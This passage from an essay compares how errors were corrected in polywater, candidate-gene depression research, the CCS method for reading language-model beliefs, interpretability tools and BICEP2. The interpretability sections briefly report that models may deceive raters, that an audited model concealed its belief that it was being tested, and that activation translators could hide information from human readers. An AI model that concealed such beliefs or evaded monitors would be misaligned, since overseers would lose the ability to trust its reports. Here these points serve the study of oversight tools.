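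Other groups found other impurities. Gardiner, Mansfield and Willing (1971), in *The spectra of polywater*, thought the liquid resembled a mixture of carbonates and salts of simple organic acids, which could have come from handling the capillaries. They also reported that no polywater formed after they steamed the apparatus thoroughly. Various chemists suspected silicone grease, vacuum-pump oil or sodium bicarbonate. The laboratories had probably not all made the same substance. But they all used a procedure that let impurities in, worked with samples too small to reveal them, and looked for the same properties, which many different impurities could produce.

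Supporters still had some evidence. T. F. Page and R. J. Jakobsen found no significant silicon, boron or aluminium in liquid from capillaries they had cleaned, and argued that a stable form of water best explained the liquid's spectrum. Deryagin pointed out that quartz barely dissolves in water, and that polywater kept its properties when he distilled it, a process that normally leaves dissolved solids behind. Manning and colleagues answered that silica sols can also be distilled, and that the high pressures in very fine pores might dissolve more silica than usual. Page and Jakobsen had reported on only three elements, so their result did not rule out sodium salts or sweat.

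Deryagin held out for about two more years while his group analysed its own condensates. In August 1973 he and his colleague N. V. Churaev wrote in *Nature* that impurities, not polymerised water, caused the anomalous properties. Physics Today's *Anomalous water an end to the anomaly* (1973) reported that he now agreed with his former opponents. The *Nature* letter began by noting that many experiments had confirmed that these strange condensates formed from water and from other liquids, and the replications were right about that.

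## The serotonin transporter gene and depression: many studies too small to test the claim

In 2003 researchers reported that a common variant of one gene makes people more likely to become depressed after stressful events. More than a hundred later papers examined the idea, and many seemed to confirm it. The data came from genetic tests, interviews and questionnaires, and researchers analysed them with standard statistics. They didn't have to spot a faint glow, as N-ray researchers had, or study a liquid that their own sweat could contaminate. But most of the studies were too small to show whether the effect existed, so even many agreeing papers provided little evidence.

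### The 2003 study

The serotonin transporter gene carries the instructions for a protein that moves serotonin, one of the brain's chemical messengers, from the space between brain cells back into the cells. A stretch of DNA called 5-HTTLPR comes in a short and a long version, and the short version leads cells to make less of the protein. Everyone inherits one copy from each parent, so a person can have two short copies, two long copies or one of each.

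The gene was a plausible candidate because the most widely prescribed antidepressants act on the transporter. However, these drugs block it, so researchers might equally have expected a variant that produces less transporter to protect against depression. Studies of a direct link between the short version and depression had given inconsistent results. Caspi and colleagues (2003), in *Influence of Life Stress on Depression*, proposed that the variant matters only under stress, much as fair skin leads to sunburn only in the sun. Geneticists call this a gene-environment interaction. The proposal was consistent with earlier experiments, in which mice and monkeys with less active versions of the gene differed from others only under stress.

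The team tested the idea on 847 white members of the Dunedin study, which had followed 1,037 New Zealand children from age three and still had 96% of them at 26. Participants used a calendar to help them remember dates and reported which of 14 kinds of stressful event, such as problems with work, money, health or relationships, they had experienced between their 21st and 26th birthdays. Interviewers then asked about depression in the past year.

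Among people with four or more stressful events, 33% of those with at least one short copy became depressed, compared with 17% of those with two long copies. The second group had only 29 people, about five of whom became depressed, so four more cases in that group would have nearly closed the gap.

The main statistical tests used all 847 participants and were less fragile, but several gave borderline results. A P value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there is no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its P value is below 0.05. The interaction had a P value of 0.02 for depressive symptoms, 0.056 for a diagnosis of depression and 0.05 for suicidal thoughts or attempts. The lowest P value, under 0.01, was for symptoms described by someone who knew the participant well. All four results came from the same people, with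 the same genes and life events, so one chance imbalance could have affected several of them, and together they are weaker confirmation than four results from separate samples would be.

Caspi and colleagues also ran a sensible negative control. Some people may be genetically inclined to get into stressful situations, so the life events might be a sign of other genes. If so, the transporter gene should also have interacted with events between ages 21 and 26 to predict depression at 18 and 21, before the events happened. The team found no such interaction. This made other genes a less likely explanation, but it could not rule out a fluke, because a chance pattern in the data at 26 would probably be missing from the earlier data too.

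### How the literature grew

The researchers wrote that speculation about clinical uses would be premature until others had replicated the finding. Some researchers nevertheless proposed selling a test for the variant to the public, according to *Much Touted “Depression Risk Gene” May Not Add to Risk After All*, a 2009 press release from the US National Institute of Mental Health. By July 2018 the 2003 paper had more than 8,000 citations, as Border and colleagues (2019) noted in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*. A candidate gene is one that researchers choose to study because of a theory about what it does. About 38% of the candidate-gene studies of depression that Border and colleagues identified had examined 5-HTTLPR.

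The hypothesis came with an explanation for failed replications. Caspi and colleagues pointed out that a real genetic effect might not appear in a sample whose members had faced different risks. This was reasonable, but it let supporters blame a failed replication on the sample, as Blondlot's supporters had blamed failures on the observer's eyes.

Researchers soon looked for similar interactions involving other genes and traits. *Vulnerability or Sensitivity to the Environment?* reviewed 315 papers from 2002 to 2015 on 34 candidate genes and a range of psychological traits and disorders. Depending on the type of environment, 67 to 83% of studies reported a significant interaction, and the success rate did not seem to depend on which gene they tested. Some of the 34 genes should have been better candidates than others, so the similar success rates suggest that the high rate came at least partly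 from how researchers ran and published the studies. The papers were also not fully independent, since about 70% used samples that appeared in other reports.

### What a significant result is worth

A study's statistical power is the probability that it will detect an effect that exists. Power depends on the size of the effect and the number of participants. Geneticists usually express the effect of a variant as an odds ratio, where 1 means no effect and 1.5 means the odds of depression are 50% higher for people with the variant.

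Border and colleagues showed how many participants such studies need, using the variant with the strongest signal in a search of the whole genome, which had an odds ratio of 1.044. A study would need about 34,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The median study of candidate genes and environments published between 2000 and 2009 had 345, which gives about a 6% chance, barely more than the 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. A study of that size would also have to find an odds ratio of about 1.35 to reach significance, so any significant result would greatly exaggerate the effect. Interactions between genes and environments are usually even harder to detect.

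Low power makes significant results rarer and less trustworthy. Suppose researchers test 10,000 hypotheses, of which 1 in 100 is true, with a power of 10% and a significance threshold of 5%. They will detect 10 of the 100 true hypotheses, but they will also get significant results for 5% of the 9,900 false ones, which is 495. Only 10 of the 505 significant results, or about 2%, are true.

The 1 in 100 is an assumption, and nobody knows the real proportion of true hypotheses. But *The Genetics of Major Depression* (2014) counted almost 200 genes that researchers had tested for a link with depression, with few robust findings, so the proportion was probably low. If 1 in 10 hypotheses were true, about 18% of the significant results would be true.

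Successful replications add very little evidence when the studies are small. With 10% power and a 5% threshold, a significant result is only twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, so each such result doubles the odds that the hypothesis is true. With 80% power, each one multiplies the odds by 16. The table shows the probability that a hypothesis is true after a run of successful, independent studies, if it had a 1 in 100 chance of being true at the start.

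| Successful studies | 10% power | 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2% | 14% |
| Two | 4% | 72% |
| Three | 7% | 98% |

At 10% power, it would take seven successes in a row to make the hypothesis more likely true than false. Even if the hypothesis were true, seven studies in a row would all succeed only once in ten million attempts. Failures are also weak evidence, because a study with 10% power fails 90% of the time when the effect is real and 95% of the time when it isn't.

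### Choosing among analyses and results

These calculations assume that each researcher runs one test and reports it whatever the result. In practice, a team studying stress and depression can run many tests. It can count all stressful events or only one kind, ask about symptoms or diagnoses, compare people with any short copies to everyone else, or look at women alone. If there is no effect, ten independent tests have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result. A researcher may sincerely believe that the analysis that gave a significant result was the right one, but the chance of a false positive is the same, as it is when a research agent chooses the analysis.

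*Financial difficulties but not other types of recent negative life events* (2016) found a strong interaction between 5-HTTLPR and money troubles, a weaker one with illness and injury, and none with problems involving partners or friends. The interaction with money troubles appeared in both Manchester and Budapest, which makes it more credible. But a theory about stress in general did not predict that pattern, and researchers could have explained the opposite pattern just as easily.

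Border and colleagues tested 5-HTTLPR for interactions in 32 ways, using different measures of depression and adversity and two statistical scales. The lowest P value was 0.041, for the number of depressive episodes and a measure of socioeconomic deprivation. They reported all 32 tests and set a stricter threshold than the usual 0.05, so they counted this as no evidence of an interaction. A team that had run or reported only that test could have published a significant interaction.

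Journals and authors also prefer positive results. In 2011 Laramie Duncan and Matthew Keller reviewed 103 studies of candidate genes and environments in psychiatry from the previous decade. According to Border and colleagues' summary of the review, 96% of first reports were significant, but only 27% of replication attempts were. The failed replications also had larger samples than the successful ones. If the effects were real, larger studies should have detected them more often.

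Overall, 65% of the studies reported positive results. Studies with 10% power should get positive results only 10% of the time, even if every hypothesis is true. The 65% rate was therefore too high for the sample sizes, unless the effects were far larger than any geneticists have since found for common variants.

### Two meta-analyses, two answers

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, which ought to solve the problem of small samples. Neil Risch and colleagues published one on 5-HTTLPR in 2009, covering 14 studies and 14,250 people. According to NIMH, they applied the 2003 study's definitions and methods and used the original data from ten of the studies. Stressful events clearly raised the risk of depression, but the short version made no difference, alone or combined with stress.

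Two years later, Katja Karg and colleagues analyzed 54 studies covering 40,749 people and reached the opposite conclusion. They included many studies that Risch's group had left out. Srijan Sen, one of Karg's co-authors, told Psychiatric News that the earlier analysis had concentrated on studies that asked people how many stressful events they had experienced, and had omitted many studies of specific stressors.

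The two groups also combined results differently. Risch's group estimated the size of the effect under a common definition. As NEJM Clinician reported, Karg's group used the Liptak-Stouffer method, which turns each study's P value into a standard score and combines the scores. This method can include studies that measured stress and depression in quite different ways. Critics objected that the analysis included studies with incompatible statistical models and outcomes other than depression, and that even effects in opposite directions could count as support.

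Combining scores also adds up any bias the studies share. Suppose there is no effect, but selective reporting raises the average score of 54 studies of equal size by 0.5. This shift is small, since a single study needs a score of about 2 to be significant. But the combined score would be 0.5 times the square root of 54, or about 3.7, which gives a P value below 0.001. Adding more studies with the same bias would make the result look even more certain.

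Karg's group had considered this danger. According to Discover's *Revenge Of The Depression Gene*, they calculated that it would take more than 700 unpublished negative studies to cancel their result, and the result survived when they dropped the 45 smallest studies. The Discover writer was still uneasy because larger studies seemed less likely to be positive. The calculation of 700 also accounts only for unpublished studies, but researchers can produce false positives by leaving some analyses out of the studies they publish.

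### Tests planned in advance

By 2013 researchers could not settle the dispute by pooling the same papers again, because they disagreed about which papers and measurements to trust. In *Protocol for a collaborative meta-analysis of 5-HTTLPR, stress, and depression*, Culverhouse, Bowes and colleagues (2013) preregistered their analysis, meaning they published the plan before they began. Marcus Munafò, who had led an earlier negative meta-analysis, and Margit Burmeister, a co-author of Karg's positive one, both co-wrote the protocol, so people on both sides had agreed on the test before anyone knew the answer.

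The group invited every team that had published on the question and had a large enough sample, as well as teams with unpublished data. Each team ran the same computer script on its own participants and sent in the results. Culverhouse and colleagues (2018) reported the combined findings in *Collaborative meta-analysis finds no evidence of a strong interaction*, which covered 31 datasets and 38,802 people of European ancestry. They examined two measures of stress, childhood maltreatment and a broader category, and two outcomes, current and lifetime depression. As positive controls, they used the known effects of sex and stress on depression, which a sound analysis should detect.

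The controls worked, with clearly higher rates of depression among women and people exposed to stress. But each short copy multiplied the effect of childhood maltreatment on the odds of lifetime depression by only 1.05 (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.21), according to *The serotonin theory of depression*, a 2022 review. The data were therefore compatible with no interaction or a small one.

Two analyses of young adults did produce P values below 0.05 in the predicted direction. They included only 583 and 1,142 people, and in both, stress appeared to protect against depression. Because stress is known to increase the risk of depression, Culverhouse and colleagues gave the results little weight. A study that did not check the effect of stress itself might have reported them as a successful replication.

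Border and colleagues tested the 18 candidate genes that depression researchers had studied most, in samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. They too preregistered their main analyses. They tested the interactions in the UK Biobank, a large study of British volunteers. The Biobank had not measured 5-HTTLPR directly, so they inferred each person's version from other parts of the genome, a method that was accurate at least about 92% of the time in tests.

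People who reported physical or sexual abuse in childhood had 1.66 times the odds of lifetime depression. The interaction between childhood abuse and 5-HTTLPR had an odds ratio of 0.988 (P = 0.919). No other candidate variant showed a significant interaction. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely related to depression than other genes, so two decades of choosing genes based on theory had worked no better than picking them at random. Border and colleagues concluded that the earlier positive findings were false.

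### The dispute over how to measure stress

Supporters argued that large studies measure stress badly. In comments that the Depression Center reproduced, Caspi cited a 2007 review which found that studies using face-to-face interviews usually replicated his result. A tick-box questionnaire about people's past will miss a lot, and such random errors make a real interaction harder to detect.

Border and colleagues had tested this objection with a simulation in which coin tosses decided half of the diagnoses and half of the reports of trauma. A sample as large as theirs would still almost always have detected an effect that a good study of 1,000 people had a 50% chance of detecting. Poor measurement therefore cannot explain why effects big enough to detect in small studies disappeared in large ones. It might still hide a much smaller effect, or one that depends on a kind of stress the UK Biobank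 did not record. Interviews are also expensive, so studies that use them tend to be small, which makes them more vulnerable to selective publication. The higher success rate of interview studies could come from better measurement or from stronger selection.

Later work has narrowed the claim. *Time moderates the interplay between 5-HTTLPR and stress on depression risk*, a 2022 meta-analysis of 22 studies and 27,383 people, found an interaction for chronic stress (odds ratio 1.43) but none for acute stress. The narrower claim is testable but needs new data, because researchers who divide old studies into enough groups will usually find the effect in one of them.

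Others have changed what the variant is supposed to do. *Conceptual Issues in Psychiatric Gene-Environment Interaction Research*, a letter replying to Duncan and Keller, argued that supposed risk variants often make people more responsive to their surroundings in general. Carriers would then do worse than non-carriers in bad conditions and better in good ones. This could be true, but it also lets researchers count more results as support, just as the idea of N1 rays let N-ray researchers count dimming as well as brightening.

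Most geneticists now search the whole genome in very large samples instead of starting from a gene chosen in advance. They have found many variants linked to depression, each with a very small effect. According to *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a 2026 review, it is therefore statistically unlikely that any single common variant will reliably show a large interaction with something as complex and variably measured as physical activity. The strong effect reported in 2003 is almost certainly illusory, although a weak effect in particular circumstances is still possible.

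Culverhouse's negative result deserves more weight than the positive meta-analysis that Bleys and colleagues published the same year, which pooled 51 studies and found an odds ratio of 1.18. Culverhouse's group fixed its analysis in advance and sought out unpublished data, whereas a review of existing studies depends on what the original researchers chose to report. Some researchers still treat the evidence as evenly balanced. *HTR1A, TPH2, and 5-HTTLPR Polymorphisms*, a 2023 study of people receiving treatment for hepatitis C, tested the variant again and described the evidence as inconsistent, citing both results.

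## Reading a language model's beliefs: an alignment method that passed its own tests

In December 2022, four researchers described a way to find out what a language model takes to be true by examining its internal activity instead of asking it. The method did well in their own tests, but within a year other researchers showed that it could pick out features unrelated to truth. People did this work without research agents, although Anthropic's automated alignment researchers reused the method in 2026.

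A model's answers may not reflect what it knows. For example, a model that learned to please human raters may make errors that the raters can't detect. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues wanted to find what a model knows without relying on its answers. They also wanted to avoid using examples with known answers, because people can't supply these for questions that are too hard for them. In a companion essay, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (2022), Burns suggested that researchers might be able to recover "superhuman beliefs" from a model.

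### Contrast-Consistent Search

A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can attach a probe, a simple formula that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. They usually choose the weights using examples whose answers they know. The method from Burns's group, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), needs no such examples.

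CCS starts with pairs of opposite statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One statement in each pair is true, but the researchers do not specify which. The two also differ in their last word, which a probe could easily detect instead of truth. To remove that difference, the researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from the activations of each "Yes" statement, and do the same for "No".

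They then adjust the probe's weights to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. If p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities that the probe gives to the two statements, the loss for one pair is:

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [min(p(yes), p(no))]²

The first part, the consistency term, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. A probe could make this term zero by always outputting 0.5, so the second part, the confidence term, is small only when at least one probability is close to zero.

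| p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

Swapping the 0.9 and 0.1 in the first row would leave the loss unchanged, so we can't tell from the loss which answer means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe using whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy.

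### The authors' own tests

Burns and colleagues tried CCS on six models and ten datasets, which included film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on most of the datasets. For the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and correcting for any bias towards one answer. A probe fitted with known answers reached 83.7%, so the activations contained more information than CCS extracted.

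The researchers also tested whether CCS was just copying the model's own answers by starting each prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions. These had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was encouraging, but the results were similar when the opening questions were answered correctly, so an unfamiliar prompt may have hurt UnifiedQA more than the false statements did.

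CCS might also have learned a quirk of one dataset. To check, the group fitted probes on one dataset and tested them on others, which is more demanding than an ordinary held-out test. Probes fitted on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other datasets, slightly better than probes fitted and tested on the same dataset.

The two tests made copying and dataset quirks less likely explanations. But in all ten datasets, the correct answer was generally the one a well-informed person would give. The tests therefore could not distinguish what a model believed from what it expected people to say, and that distinction matters most for a method meant to reveal beliefs that people don't share.

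Burns and colleagues also applied principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the direction along which data vary most, to the differences between paired statements. This got 70.1% without requiring the probabilities to be consistent. They took the result as a sign that truth is a prominent feature inside language models. It could equally mean that the consistency requirement, the main reason to think CCS was finding beliefs, contributed very little.

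### A perfect loss for any feature

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a low loss is no evidence that a probe has found truth. Their proof works for any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Suppose a probe sets p(yes) to 1 and p(no) to 0 for every question with an even number of letters, and does the reverse for the rest. The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence term is zero too. The probe therefore reaches the lowest possible loss by tracking only whether the number of letters is even.

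They also proved that, for any probe and any way of sorting the questions, there is another probe that sorts them that way and has the same loss. This second proof uses a slightly corrected version of the formula, because the original favoured low probabilities for no good reason.

Neither proof shows that CCS would find such a probe in practice. Its probes are simple weighted sums, which may be unable to count letters, and truth might be easier to find than any other feature. But whether CCS finds truth then depends on which features are prominent in the activations, and only experiments can determine that.

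### Bananas, sheds and Alice

The team, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, had hoped to use CCS to build a deception detector. They tested it on film reviews with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). With ordinary prompts, the probes were good at telling positive reviews from negative ones. The researchers then added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt and fitted 50 probes from different random starting points. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many probes instead separated the banana prompts from the shed prompts perfectly.

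CCS can learn this even though both statements in a pair end in the same word, because a probe can combine the word with the answer. For example, it can favour "positive" in banana prompts and "negative" in shed prompts. The proof describes this kind of probe. A probe that responded only to the word would give both statements the same probability and so have a high loss.

Real film reviews do not end in "Shed", so the next experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive. In another experiment, the examples in the prompt showed Alice, an anti-capitalist, answering wrongly whenever a text was about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes then got the company questions wrong, as Alice would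 have, but did well on other topics. Here the simpler methods mostly still answered correctly.

These experiments worked much like Robert Wood's test with a piece of wood in Blondlot's laboratory. The researchers put something other than truth in the prompt and could then check whether the method reported it as truth.

Farquhar and colleagues cautioned that a probe that seems to track Alice's opinion might only be detecting whether her answer and the proposed answer are the same word. The effect was also weaker in T5-FLAN-XXL, a model with extra training in following instructions. Alice had to state her view several times before the result was as clear. Today's assistants have had far more of this training, so the experiments do not show how easily a similar distraction would mislead a probe used on them.

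A further test, which added nothing misleading, used questions designed to exploit common misconceptions. Probes on Chinchilla were more accurate when the prompt included an instruction to interpret each question literally. If a probe were reading the model's knowledge, the instruction should not have mattered. Researchers can choose the prompt that works best when they know the answers, but CCS is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows.

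### What survives of the original result

Some of the best evidence in favour of CCS came from a critic. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, fitted a single probe on many datasets at once, and it did about as well as separate probes for each. CCS had therefore found something the datasets share.

But Roger also found that untrained probes with random weights averaged 75% on some easy datasets. Burns and colleagues had not measured this. They scored each probe by the better of two readings, which raises any probe's score but explains little of the 75%. Coin tosses scored the same way would average about 52% on 400 questions, the size of most of their test sets. The activations must have contained so much information related to the answers that even arbitrary weighted sums picked some of it up. Burns replied that CCS was still much better than random probes,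 since going from 75% to 95% cuts errors by a factor of five.

Next, Roger removed the direction CCS had found from the activations and ran CCS again. On UnifiedQA, accuracy fell only from 92% to 91%. After 20 rounds, accuracy was still only slightly lower, so there were at least 20 candidates for the model's "beliefs". Burns agreed that his group had not found a unique direction, but thought the 20 directions might all sort statements roughly the same way.

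Roger also checked the loss on questions the probes had not seen. It was sometimes higher than 0.2, the loss of a probe that always answers 0.4. The probes could be accurate without being consistent, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that consistency had led them to the truth.

The reported accuracy was real, as was the thick liquid in Deryagin's capillaries, but the researchers' argument about what they had found failed. Language models do contain information about which answers are correct, and pairs of opposite statements help extract it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) reports that simple probes can recover correct answers even from models trained to make errors. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to repair CCS by normalising activations in groups, so that a distracting feature is less prominent.

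Removing distractions would not solve the problem of Alice. Representing what various people believe would help a model predict human writing, and anyone's beliefs can be consistent. A probe that finds a consistent set of beliefs might have found those of a character, a political group or a typical internet user.

### Untrained networks as negative controls

Roger's random probes were a negative control, because a probe that has learned nothing cannot have discovered a model's beliefs. Image recognition researchers had used a similar control years earlier to test saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led a network to its decision. A map for a picture of a bird might highlight the beak, which looks like a sensible explanation.

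Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and compared the saliency maps before and after. They randomised all the weights at once, layer after layer, or a single layer at a time. The weights hold everything the network has learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change when they do. In a second test, they compared the maps with those from a network trained on pictures with shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, the tests showed that some methods, including guided backpropagation, produced maps that did not depend on the weights or the training data. Such a map may accurately outline a bird without explaining why the network classified it as one.

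A control can also mislead. In a picture of a single object, good and bad maps may both highlight the object because there is little else to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests with pictures of two things, such as a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the item each network had learned to name and produced a visibly different map for a random network, so it passed this version of the test.

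Researchers have since applied the same control to sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for studying language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large collection. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as anger or legal language. There are too many features for people to inspect, so researchers often have a language model describe each one. They then score how well the description predicts when the feature is active.

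*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights. These models had learned nothing from text, yet automated interpretability scores did not distinguish them from trained models. A likely reason is that even a random network passes on information about which words are in its input. A feature that responds to one word is easy to describe, whether or not the network has learned anything. A high score therefore shows that a feature is easy to describe, but researchers need other evidence that the feature reflects something the model has learned.

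*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a demonstration in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon and a careless statistical analysis seemed to show brain activity. The apparent activity disappeared after a standard correction for running many tests. The paper argues that interpretability has a deeper problem, because a complete record of a network's computations can be compatible with several explanations. Farquhar's proof is an example, since it shows that many different probes have the same loss. The paper recommends that researchers treat explanations as statistical claims and test them against alternatives.

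### Testing whether the tools are useful

Researchers can also test whether a tool does a practical job better than a simpler method. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared probes on sparse autoencoder features with ordinary probes on raw activations. The ordinary probes were better on average in every setting. Simple methods also did about as well as the autoencoders at other jobs where the autoencoders had seemed promising, such as finding flawed datasets.

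In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers wrote that they had been "initially tricked by promising results", which disappeared each time they looked hard for a strong competing method. They had wanted the autoencoders to perform better. They also noted that others had published few negative results, and that each positive study examined a single example, with comparisons of uneven quality. Researchers studying the serotonin transporter gene had similarly published few negative results.

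In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' requests that differed from those used to build the detector. Ordinary probes did better and took little compute, and the team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. In December the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it would also spend less effort on reverse-engineering whole networks and more on specific safety problems, and would measure progress on proxy tasks.

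Testing a method on a practical task makes it harder for researchers to fool themselves with a plausible explanation. But scoring the task requires known answers, and ordinary probes need them too. Researchers can therefore learn little from the comparison about cases where nobody knows the answer, which CCS was meant for. A tool that performs worse at detection may also be good for exploring a model when researchers do not yet know what to look for. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still described sparse autoencoders as a "valuable tool" in June.

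The original reason for using sparse autoencoders is now also in dispute. Researchers turned to them because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. One famous neuron, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that much of the field, himself included, misread this evidence. He blames design flaws in an early image network and says weak tools made them look worse. He reports that with ordinary design improvements, at least 99% of the neurons in the network's last layer are easy to interpret. He calls this a working hypothesis. It depends on judging which neurons are easy to interpret, and Heap's result is a reason to check such judgements against random networks.

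Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from trying to explain networks completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team now favours work likely to improve safety within 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the written reasoning may miss more. The team has found it difficult to fully explain a model's mechanisms but has made progress in translating internal activity into text.

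*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such translator. It consists of two copies of the model under study, one trained to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that Claude sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so.

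As with CCS, there is a gap between what the training rewards and what is true. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the two copies could in principle learn to pass information through wording that misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente's group found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and checked its case studies with other methods, including changing the prompt. Anthropic already bases some monitors on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

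## What corrected the errors in human science

Researchers often got the original result when they repeated the work on N-rays, polywater, the serotonin transporter gene and Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), so repetition alone could not settle any of these cases. The table compares what sustained each error with what ended it.

| Case | What sustained the error | Who exposed it | Kind of test | Time from first report |
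|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-rays | Observers knew when to expect a brighter glow, and supporters blamed failures on poor eyesight | Salvioni, a former believer, and Wood, a sceptical visitor | Turning off the lamp; secretly swapping the source | About 18 months |
| Polywater | Laboratories copied a procedure that let impurities in, and had too little liquid to analyse | Rousseau and Porto, then several other groups | Chemical analysis; heavy water | 8 years to strong evidence of contamination, 11 to Deryagin's retraction |
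| Transporter gene and depression | Small samples, flexible analyses and selective publication | Risch's group, then Culverhouse's and Border's | Much larger samples, later with analyses fixed in advance | 6 years to the first large negative result, about 15 to the preregistered ones |
| CCS | Test questions on which the truth and common opinion agreed | Farquhar's group and Roger | A proof, planted distractions and untrained probes | 1 year |

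Several of the people who exposed these errors had hoped the findings were true. Salvioni believed in N-rays, Farquhar's team wanted to build a deception detector with CCS, and Culverhouse's group included authors from both sides of the dispute. People who have used a method often know best where it might fail, and they can check it independently if they run a test that does not share its assumptions.

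Some errors took longer to correct than others partly because the decisive test was harder to run. Researchers could retest CCS on a computer, but the gene studies needed tens of thousands of participants, and polywater chemists needed more liquid than most of them had. Difficulty does not explain every delay, since nobody in Nancy ran a blind test of N-rays, although one would have been easy in 1903.

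### BICEP2: a correction in less than a year

Cosmologists corrected a prominent error much faster. In March 2014 the team behind BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, announced that it had found traces of gravitational waves from the birth of the universe. According to the theory of inflation, the universe expanded enormously in its first fraction of a second. This expansion should have produced gravitational waves that left a faint swirling pattern, called B-modes, in the polarisation of the cosmic microwave background, the oldest observable light.

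*Detection of B-Mode Polarization at Degree Angular Scales by BICEP2* (Ade, Aikin and colleagues, 2014) described the strength of gravitational waves from the early universe with a number called r, which is zero if there are none. It estimated r at 0.20, with an uncertainty range of 0.15 to 0.27. It also calculated that if r were zero, chance would produce such a strong signal only about three times in a trillion.

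That calculation accounted for chance but not for other sources of the same pattern. Dust grains in our galaxy line up with its magnetic field and give off polarised light, which also contains B-modes. BICEP2 observed at only one frequency, 150 gigahertz, so its own data could not separate dust from gravitational waves. Existing dust models predicted a signal five to ten times too weak to explain the excess, but the team acknowledged that these models rested on too little public data to rule dust out. Older maps at 100 gigahertz gave slight evidence against dust. However, when the team simulated skies in which dust caused the whole excess, 45 of 500 simulations gave stronger evidence against dust than the real data did.

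The team had checked its instrument thoroughly, dividing the data in many ways and finding the signal in every part. *BICEP2 / Keck Array V* (2015) then reported that a successor telescope, the Keck Array, had confirmed the signal with high statistical significance. But both telescopes observed the same patch of sky at the same frequency, so dust would have produced the same signal in both. The Keck Array replicated the observation without testing the explanation, as did the laboratories that copied Deryagin's procedure.

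A rival team had the data to test whether dust could explain the BICEP2 signal. The European satellite Planck had mapped the whole sky at several frequencies, including 353 gigahertz, where dust is about 25 times brighter than at 150 gigahertz. The primordial pattern would not brighten in this way. In September 2014 the Planck team reported enough dust around the BICEP2 field to explain the signal. The uncertainties were large because Planck's maps of any one region were much noisier than BICEP2's.

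The two teams then combined their data. *A Joint Analysis of BICEP2/Keck Array and Planck Data* (Ade, Aghanim and colleagues, 2015) found that the pattern in the South Pole maps clearly matched the one in Planck's 353-gigahertz map, as expected if dust caused much of the signal. Once the teams allowed for dust, their estimate of r fell from 0.20 to 0.048, with a range of 0.016 to 0.083. Even without any gravitational waves, a result this far from zero would occur about 8% of the time. They concluded only that r was probably below 0.12. Inflation may still have produced gravitational waves, but the 2014 signal was not good evidence of them.

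The BICEP2 team had made this correction easier. In its paper, the team named dust as the rival explanation and identified the kind of data that could test it, and it put its measurements online. By June 2014 other cosmologists had pointed out a mistake in the team's argument against dust, and the team corrected it in the published version. It also helped that a competitor, Planck, had already collected the right data for its own purposes. A field cannot count on that, and without Planck's data the confirmation from the Keck Array might have stood for years.

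### Symptoms of pathological science

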